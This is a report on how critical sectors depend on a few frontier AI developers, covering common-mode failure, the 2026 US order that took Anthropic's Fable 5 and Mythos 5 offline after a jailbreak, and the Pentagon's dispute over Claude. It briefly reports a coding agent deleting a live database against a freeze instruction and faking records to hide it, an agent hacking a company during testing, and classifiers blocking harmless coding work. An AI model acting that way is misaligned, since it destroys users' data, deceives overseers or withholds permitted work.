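# Dependence on frontier AI models in critical sectors: control, reliability and responsibility

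## How one model comes to serve many sectors

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as summarising a contract, writing software, reading a chart and planning a series of steps. Earlier commercial systems mostly did one job each, so a bank's fraud detector and a factory's inspection software came from different makers and had little in common. Most of today's frontier models are large language models. The company that trains a model, called the developer, adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts text well, then trains it further to follow instructions and operate software tools. The developer also decides how the model behaves and who may use it.

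Most customers use the same parameters. A bank and a machine builder each adapt the model to their work by sending their own instructions and documents with each request, which costs far less than training a model. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few companies attempt it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert synthesis that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, attributed market concentration to this up-front cost and to advantages that grow with size, such as the user data that a large developer can use to train its next model.

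The organizations that use frontier models have little else in common. Google's Big Sleep, a security tool built on a Gemini model, found an exploitable memory flaw in the SQLite database software in 2024, before the flawed code reached an official release. Microbiologists at Imperial College London used Google's AI co-scientist, another Gemini system, to generate hypotheses about how genetic material spreads between species of bacteria. Financial advisers at Morgan Stanley search the bank's research library with an assistant that runs on an OpenAI model. C.H. Robinson, a freight broker, uses language-model software to read shippers' emails and reply with quotes. Siemens sells factory engineers an assistant that drafts code for machine controllers, using OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, ran AI workflows on Anthropic's Claude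 models and, as Fortune (2026) reported, moved many of them elsewhere after a dispute with the company.

### The path of one request

Suppose a clerk at a bank opens a payment that the bank's software has flagged as suspicious and clicks a button to summarise the case. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own work. It bought the software from an application vendor. The software gathers the payment record and the customer's history, adds the vendor's instructions, and sends all of this to the vendor's servers. The bank can turn the feature off or limit which staff may use it, but it usually cannot read or edit the vendor's instructions.

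The vendor's servers select a model and version, then send the request through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requesting a service from another program. The vendor can rewrite its instructions to the model, switch to a cheaper model or drop the feature. If it changes the model, the clerk may notice only that the summaries read a little differently.

In this example the vendor buys its access through a cloud company, which rents out computing power. The cloud company checks the vendor's account, limits the number of requests and routes this request to a data centre. It can suspend the account or lower the limit, and a power failure in its building can also end the service. It may also compete with the developer whose model it sells. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, an article on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, listed Microsoft,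 Amazon, Google and Broadcom as companies Anthropic relies on for computing infrastructure. The prospectus warned that the large cloud companies have their own AI models and could favour them in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity.

A safety classifier, a separate program that blocks requests or outputs it rates as dangerous, may check the bundle on the developer's servers before the model processes it. The model then produces the summary a fragment at a time, and a classifier may check that too. The developer can tighten the classifier, replace the version behind a product name, refuse a customer or shut the model down. Its control depends, however, on how customers access the model. Some cloud companies run a developer's model on machines they operate themselves, where the developer controls the service mainly through its contract and the versions it supplies. According to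 NDTV Profit, Anthropic also acknowledged in its prospectus that its checks on customers' identities vary by access channel.

The answer returns by the same route. The cloud company meters it, the vendor's software formats it, and the clerk reads it before deciding whether to release the payment. A government can also interrupt the service. Fortune (2026) reported that a US Commerce Department export-control order led Anthropic to disable two models for all users in June 2026. The vendor, the cloud company, the developer and a government can therefore each stop the clerk's summary, but the bank has a contract for it only with the vendor.

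Blame, like control, is hard to assign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, notes that responsibility for an AI system's harms is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that outsiders often cannot trace a harm to a particular design choice (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

### Withdrawal, outage and fault

The chain can fail the bank in three ways. A withdrawal is a deliberate end or suspension of access to a model, by its developer or on a government's order. An outage is an unplanned loss of access caused by a technical failure at the developer, a cloud company or a network. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* described frequent outages at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, when demand for its programming tool, Claude Code, strained the company's computing capacity.

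A fault is a wrong output or unwanted action by a model that is running normally. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, gives an example from Replit, a maker of programming software. Replit's coding agent, an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with little human oversight, deleted a live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes. It then generated about 4,000 fake records that masked the loss.

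A customer's options depend on these differences. Waiting is a reasonable plan during an outage, because the same service normally comes back. A withdrawn model may never come back, though a developer that retires one on schedule can give notice. A fault is harder to catch because the service keeps running. If the bank's screen shows a fluent summary with a wrong date, the clerk has no reason to turn to the manual procedure. Tightening a safety classifier is a borderline case, because the developer leaves the model running but removes part of what it did. For a customer whose work the classifier now blocks, the effect is the same as a withdrawal.

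### When convenience becomes dependence

Heavy use of a model is weak evidence of dependence on it. Better evidence is how critical the task is, how long it can wait, and what fallback exists. A fallback is the model, software or human procedure that takes over when the usual model is no longer available.

The clerk's summary is a convenience by these tests. The task matters, but the clerk can read the file instead in perhaps ten minutes. A quarterly review of the bank's loans is more critical, but it can wait two days, and the analysts who wrote the last one by hand still work there. The bank might also use the model to screen instant payments as customers make them, a critical task that can wait only seconds. When the model is unavailable, the bank can carry on with some loss of accuracy if it has an older rule-based screening program ready. If it scrapped that program to save the licence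 fee, it must either stop the payments or let them through unchecked.

An organization begins to depend on a model when its fallback takes longer to start than the task can wait. It depends on the model more if the fallback also can't handle the workload. For example, a team that can review 200 payments a day can do little to replace a system that screens 50,000.

Fallbacks can also take months to build. In June 2026, about three months after breaking with Anthropic, the Department of War announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider," according to Fortune. That figure is the department's own. Even with a large budget and a strong motive to leave, the department could still have had up to a third of its workflows on Anthropic's models.

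The growth of agents shortens the time that tasks can wait. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual market report by a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, finds that agents now account for 80% of all tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers reach hundreds of models. OpenRouter is only one channel, and its users are unlikely to resemble a typical bank, but the shift towards agents still matters. A person whose assistant stops responding can often do the job by hand, but an agent that works through a queue of orders overnight may have nobody watching it, so a failure may go unnoticed until morning.

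### What the market figures measure

Many of the organisations that publish figures on AI adoption have a stake in the market. Menlo Ventures estimated that business spending on deploying generative AI reached $177 billion by September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier. Ramp, which provides companies with payment cards and expense software, can see what its customers buy. Its *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reported that 56.8% of them paid for AI in October 2026. In a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 162 enterprises named the main platform on which they build and coordinate agents (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

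| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business spending on model APIs, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | Menlo Ventures |
| Share of Ramp's business customers that paid the developer, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given | Ramp |
| Share of surveyed enterprises that named its agent platform as primary, August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% | Marshall |

Anthropic ranks first on money and paying customers but last of the three as a foundation for agents. The rows are consistent because they count different things, and Marshall's distinction between using a platform and building on it helps explain the difference. Of the enterprises that had OpenAI's agent tools in their systems, 69% made them their primary platform, compared with 38% for Anthropic's. A firm can cancel a subscription quickly, but moving workflows it has built on one company's tools takes substantial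 work. Anthropic's 11% comes from only 18 respondents, however, so the exact share deserves little weight.

The sources broadly agree that three companies hold most of the market. Menlo Ventures estimates that three developers receive 95% of API spending. Trout and colleagues, citing another publication, attribute more than 80% of deployments to three providers. Models with downloadable parameters, which a user can run without the developer, accounted for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending in Menlo Ventures' estimate, so spending figures overstate how concentrated usage is.

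There is also evidence that many firms are only lightly exposed. Ramp found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that these are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee per month, which casts doubt on the claim that the whole economy would halt without these models.

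Ramp's percentages also imply that at least half of the firms paying for AI paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives them a possible fallback. The shares that paid each company add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of firms paid any AI company, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. Payment records cannot show whether any of these firms have tried running their important work on the second company's models.

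Spending is a poor guide to how critical a use is, because screening a payment may cost a fraction of a cent while a programmer's experiments cost thousands of dollars. Customer counts also miss indirect use. The bank in the example pays its application vendor, so it may not appear among the developer's customers. The newsletter Big Technology reported Anthropic's statement that the number of customers paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 1,500 in December 2025 to 11,900 in June 2026. Large accounts grew rapidly, but these figures don't show whether losing the model for a day would inconvenience those customers or stop their business. Few published figures show how much critical work would stop. Producing one would require asking firms how long each task can wait and when they last tested the fallback.

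### Common-mode failure

Without such figures, the case for concern rests on the structure of the market. Bengio and colleagues found that widespread reliance on a few models creates single points of failure. These models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A fault or vulnerability in one model can spread to every application it powers and cause harm in several sectors at once. Because each model has so many uses, it is very difficult for developers or regulators to track them all, and so to test the model thoroughly before release. Fixing a model after release is also hard, because it disrupts users' operations.

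The 2026 finding describes a mechanism, but Bengio and colleagues did not estimate its probability or cost because, as the 2025 edition explained, there was little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure and no reliable method for working out how a failure would spread through connected systems. The finding also concentrates on faults and vulnerabilities, but the withdrawal of a model with no defect can affect just as many sectors.

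Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share one component. A hypothetical example with 100 firms shows why it deserves separate treatment. Each firm loses its model 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year.

Suppose first that each of the 100 firms has its own supplier, and that the suppliers fail independently and are each down 1% of the time. On average, one firm is down at any moment. The chance that exactly 20 are down together is the number of ways to choose 20 firms from 100, about 5.4 × 10^20, multiplied by 0.01^20 for the firms that are down and by 0.99^80 for the rest, which gives 2.4 × 10^-20. Including the cases with 21 or more firms down raises this by only about 4%, to 2.5 × 10^-20, so in practice it never happens.

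If all 100 firms instead share one supplier that is also down 1% of the time, the average number of firms down at any moment is still one. But all 100 are now down at once for about 88 hours a year.

The shared arrangement can even look better from day to day. With independent suppliers, at least one firm is in trouble 63% of the time, whereas with the shared supplier no firm is in trouble 99% of the time, so a manager who judges by ordinary weeks would prefer it. Sharing can also have a real advantage, because a large supplier can afford better engineers and more spare equipment. If it were down only 0.1% of the time, the average loss would fall by 90%. But 100 simultaneous failures may do far more harm than 100 separate ones. When one bank cannot screen payments, its customers can pay through another, which is impossible if every bank has the same problem at the same time.

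Shared dependence on one provider is a direct problem for insurers, because pooling works only when policyholders' losses mostly occur independently. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, warned that a defect at one large provider would cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. They advised insurers to exclude losses from failures at upstream model providers, which they consider currently uninsurable.

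The actual market lies between the two extremes. If three suppliers of nearly equal size serve the 100 firms, and each is down 1% of the time independently of the others, the average number of firms down at any moment is still one. At least one supplier is down about 3% of the time, so losing about a third of the firms at once becomes fairly common. More than half the firms are down only when two suppliers fail together, which happens about 0.03% of the time, and all 100 are down one millionth of the time.

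Those last two numbers depend heavily on the assumption of independence. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguished single-model risk, where many organisations adopt the same model, from multi-model risk, where different models fail together. They also criticised the European Union's AI Act for presuming systemic risk mainly from the amount of computation used to train a model. Such a threshold can miss a smaller system deeply embedded in critical infrastructure and include a very large one that few important services use.

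Multi-model risk means a second supplier may protect the bank less than it appears to. Different models can make the same mistakes on the same inputs, a problem known as correlated errors. Their developers may also rent servers from the same cloud company, so one power failure could make both the usual model and its replacement unavailable.

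## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to them, and by that night Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone. The order was an export control, a rule on what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. The department let a limited group of organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never before used an export control to take a commercial AI product off the market.

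### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Fable 5 to the public with safety classifiers and other measures meant to block dangerous uses, and only these measures kept ordinary customers from using the abilities of Mythos 5.

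A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one opens up something specific. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that the government had approved the release after testing the model.

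### Friday 12 June

The events leading to the order began with a report from Amazon, which is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers. Amazon's researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

When the report arrived, the administration was already worried about who might get access to Mythos. A couple of weeks earlier, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the model, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the entity was a global telecom company and Anthropic had cut it off without needing a threat.

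Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. The written order arrived at 5:21 pm. Fortune reported that both models were offline by 10 pm.

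Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined to either fix the bypass or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said the administration had issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. The source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company never refused. Sacks spoke on the record, unlike the source, but both sides had a strong interest in how the dispute was reported.

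### Why an order about foreign nationals reached everyone

The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It took effect immediately, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and risked those penalties if it guessed wrong, so it shut out Americans too.

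When a bank clerk uses software built on a model, the model's developer may see only the account of the vendor that wrote the software. The vendor and the bank may both be American while the clerk is Canadian. Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would have stopped many foreign users but missed that clerk. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, warned that the same problem applied to internal tools and autonomous agents that pass requests to the models without a person logging in.

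Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences. Each individually validated licence requires an application through a government web portal, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. That procedure suits a company selling machines to a few foreign buyers, but it is hard to see how it could work for a model that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use.

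Access was partly restored two weeks later, when the Commerce Department approved a list of organisations and exempted their foreign employees, so Anthropic no longer had to know each person's nationality. With a few days' notice, such a list might have kept at least some customers connected. The worldwide shutdown resulted from the order's timing and wording as much as from the concern behind it.

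### The legal instrument

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US controls on goods and technology with civilian and military uses. It acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. They take effect without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires.

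Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

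The statute gives the department some support, since its text in the U.S. Code mentions, as an example of an interim control, informing a person that a licence is required. But the provision applies to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process, which must include a notice and comment period. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed that process.

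Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reported that he was contrasting the order with ordinary licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. His answer therefore did not settle whether the government first had to identify the models as an emerging technology.

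A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. A customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's parameters stay on the developer's machines. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under those controls. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

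Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the part of the order covering foreigners inside the United States. The regulations treat releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

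Commerce's best reply may be that access to a model leaks technology gradually through distillation, in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of extracting its models' capabilities this way. The Harvard essay answers with the object-code rule. If sharing object code isn't a release even though someone could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it, it is hard to see why every conversation with a model should be a release just because distillation is possible.

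*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggested another route to the same result, in which some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein found the order's legal framework at least plausible, but he wrote before the letter became public. The letter named the two models and required a licence for them without mentioning particular outputs.

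The order's geographic reach is the hardest part to defend, because it put a Canadian programmer in Toronto under the same rule as a military hacker in Beijing. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give a factual basis for fears about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person in every country on that ground.

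No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June to have it set aside. The company dropped the case after access to the models returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company.

### The case for the order and the case against it

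Lutnick gave diversion as the government's reason, writing that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Responding to reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

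This position draws much of its strength from how the product was built. Outside researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, and behind those safeguards was the model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer widely. The examples in Amazon's report show what its researchers extracted, and a foreign intelligence service would have had more time and no reason to report what it found. A mistaken shutdown is also easier to reverse than a mistaken decision to leave a model online, because Anthropic can switch a model back on but nobody can recall a vulnerability from an adversary who has already found it. If Sacks's account is right, the government had also tried persuasion before it issued the order.

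Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers no new ability. It tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could also match Fable 5 on the single demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. They included Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, two OpenAI models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The order left those models on sale, so it could hardly keep the same ability from Chinese military intelligence. Anthropic also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. Reuters reported that over 80 security specialists, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, wrote publicly to ask the administration to lift the restrictions.

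These tests came from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and compared results on the examples in the report. They are weaker evidence of what a more determined user could have done with the technique, although Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Anthropic's account also became less favourable to the company. On 12 June it described a demonstration that had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. On 30 June it also acknowledged the exploit code.

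Still, the government has published nothing comparable. Kessler said that the department's technical assessments come from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, researchers at the centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A classified evaluation may have produced different results. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case about this particular jailbreak, but the government's general worry about a powerful model with breakable safeguards remains reasonable.

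The two sides disagree less on principle than the dispute suggests. In its statement objecting to the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Days earlier, Amodei had argued for a power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic objected that the order came in a private letter that gave no specific details of the danger and set no standard the company could meet to have the order lifted.

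A defender of the order can reply that no such statute existed on 12 June, and that a hearing is of little use if an adversary can exploit the flaw immediately. That is a good argument for an emergency power, but a weaker one for leaving the criteria unstated after the initial response. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, which would let every developer know in advance what kind of capability concerns the government.

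The lack of a standard also raised suspicion about the government's motive. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the new order. Congress has started to consider a legislative alternative. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter questioning Commerce's authority, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) links the bill to a later incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked a technology company during testing.

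### How the models came back

Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. Anthropic described these organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The letter also let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Rozenshtein had pointed out that shutting them out could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

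On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft were still waiting and were promised only that it would return as quickly as possible. Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners in the US and abroad.

Fable 5 returned as a slightly different service. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model.

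The classifier also flags harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones get through, a buffer it calls a safety margin. Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier model, and the new classifier flags even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no rate. A programmer may therefore ask Fable 5 to find an ordinary bug and get the answer from Opus 4.8. This is a nuisance for most people, but a company that has tested and approved one model for a task now has a second model doing part of the work.

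Anthropic also made promises to the government. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by two of the lawyers who had represented Legion, lists the three in Lutnick's letter: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, computing capacity for joint research, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

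The letter allowed Commerce to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers object that the letter defined no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. Customers had no part in the settlement. A business that builds on Fable 5 now depends partly on Anthropic keeping commitments whose exact terms are not public.

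### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

The June dispute arose partly because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic had begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and after Fable 5's return it published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

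Four scores determine the level:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth measures how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

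The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for instance when no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and assessors don't score the other three factors.

Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could. The same output would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

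On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the June jailbreak would also be at or near CJS-0, since other models could do everything in it. So the scale builds in the argument that Anthropic had made against the order. It is still sensible to ask what an attacker gains, and Amazon, which reported the bypass, is helping to draft the scale. But when several developers release stronger models in quick succession, each release raises the baseline, so the same dangerous output earns a lower score even though attackers as a group have become more capable. A government worried about the total level of danger might reasonably want a second measure that doesn't depend on what other models can do.

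### The restricted first release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a milder intervention in the same month. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. In Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), a source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure of the safeguards. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

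OpenAI complied on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. About 20 companies got access, all with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The limit applied to all three versions, including Luna, which OpenAI had designed for speed and low cost. OpenAI did not say whether any of the 20 were foreign. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards broad release in the coming weeks. It objected to making the arrangement permanent, saying it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders who needed them.

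OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and no licence requirement backed the request. An executive order of 2 June had set out a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access before a release, and it stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. But OpenAI received the request while its main rival's best models were offline under threat of criminal penalties. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway. A developer that hears this is likely to treat a request almost as an instruction.

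OpenAI also had to hold back a model, even though it was on better terms with the administration than Anthropic was. This weakens the theory that the administration was only punishing Anthropic. Unlike the Anthropic order, the restriction on GPT-5.6 took no working service away from customers, because nobody had yet built anything on it. But it determined which companies could use a stronger model first, and that head start could matter to their competitors even if the preview lasted only a few weeks.

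### How much harm the withdrawal did

The June order shows that the US government can remove a frontier model worldwide in an evening. It is much weaker evidence of how much harm such a removal does, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and few organisations can rebuild an important process around a new model in that time. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a company that had switched to Fable 5 on Tuesday could usually return to its previous model on Friday night.

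Greenberg Traurig warned in a guide that some software adopts the newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without having chosen it. Changing back to an earlier model might also require a fresh review if the company had promised its customers a particular model or worked under rules that required testing. These are plausible ways to lose time or money, but the guide doesn't report that any company did.

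Legion made the clearest claim of loss of any named business. Its development team included Canadians working from Canada, and it told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". In its complaint, Legion called Fable 5 integral to building and operating its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). That was a strong claim, since the model was three days old and the same developer's older models were still running. Legion's better argument was that, in such a fast-moving field, it could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension. The court never tested either claim, and legal software is much less critical than a power grid or a payment system.

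The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was evaluating the models. This interrupted public safety work, but it was not an operational failure in a hospital or a bank.

Reuters, The Next Web and S&P Global name no bank, hospital, utility or freight company that suffered a measured loss. This is only limited evidence that none did, because an organisation that has just lost a security tool has good reason not to publicise it. If any organisations did suffer losses, they were most likely Mythos 5 partners. These partners were using the model to find weaknesses in important systems, they had no public equivalent from Anthropic, and even the first to regain access waited two weeks. A vulnerability that one of them would have found in that time may have stayed open a little longer. That delay would matter, but it would rarely show up as an identifiable loss.

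## The Pentagon's removal of Claude from military systems

The US military had been using Claude for almost two years when the Department of War ordered its removal in March 2026. This case is therefore better evidence than the June order of how hard it is to remove a model that people have built their work around. It also led two courts to consider how much control a developer keeps over a model after delivering it.

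### How Claude entered military work

Anthropic says it has supported the US military since June 2024 and that it was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. It reached military users largely through other companies. In November 2024 Anthropic, the data-analysis contractor Palantir and Amazon's cloud division announced that they would offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Other defence contractors built Claude into products they sold to the government, or used it to make those products.

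The public record describes the military's permitted uses of Claude more clearly than its actual uses. By January 2026 the usage policy for the department's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. An appeals court wrote in April that the department had used Claude "in connection with various military operations", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

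Until early 2026 the department treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. Its counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department. A month later Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

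### The two excluded uses

Anthropic's usage policy had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

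Amodei gave practical reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. For instance, an agency may lawfully hold scattered records about many people, and a model could combine them into detailed profiles faster than any team of analysts. Anthropic also feared that Claude would collect more about Americans than its user intended. The company thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people.

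The department thought that a supplier's terms of service should not add to the limits that the law and the chain of command set on military action. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who now uses the title Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. In his best example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. An officer facing incoming missiles may have no time to make that call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but even the limited role that policy gave it would worry a commander.

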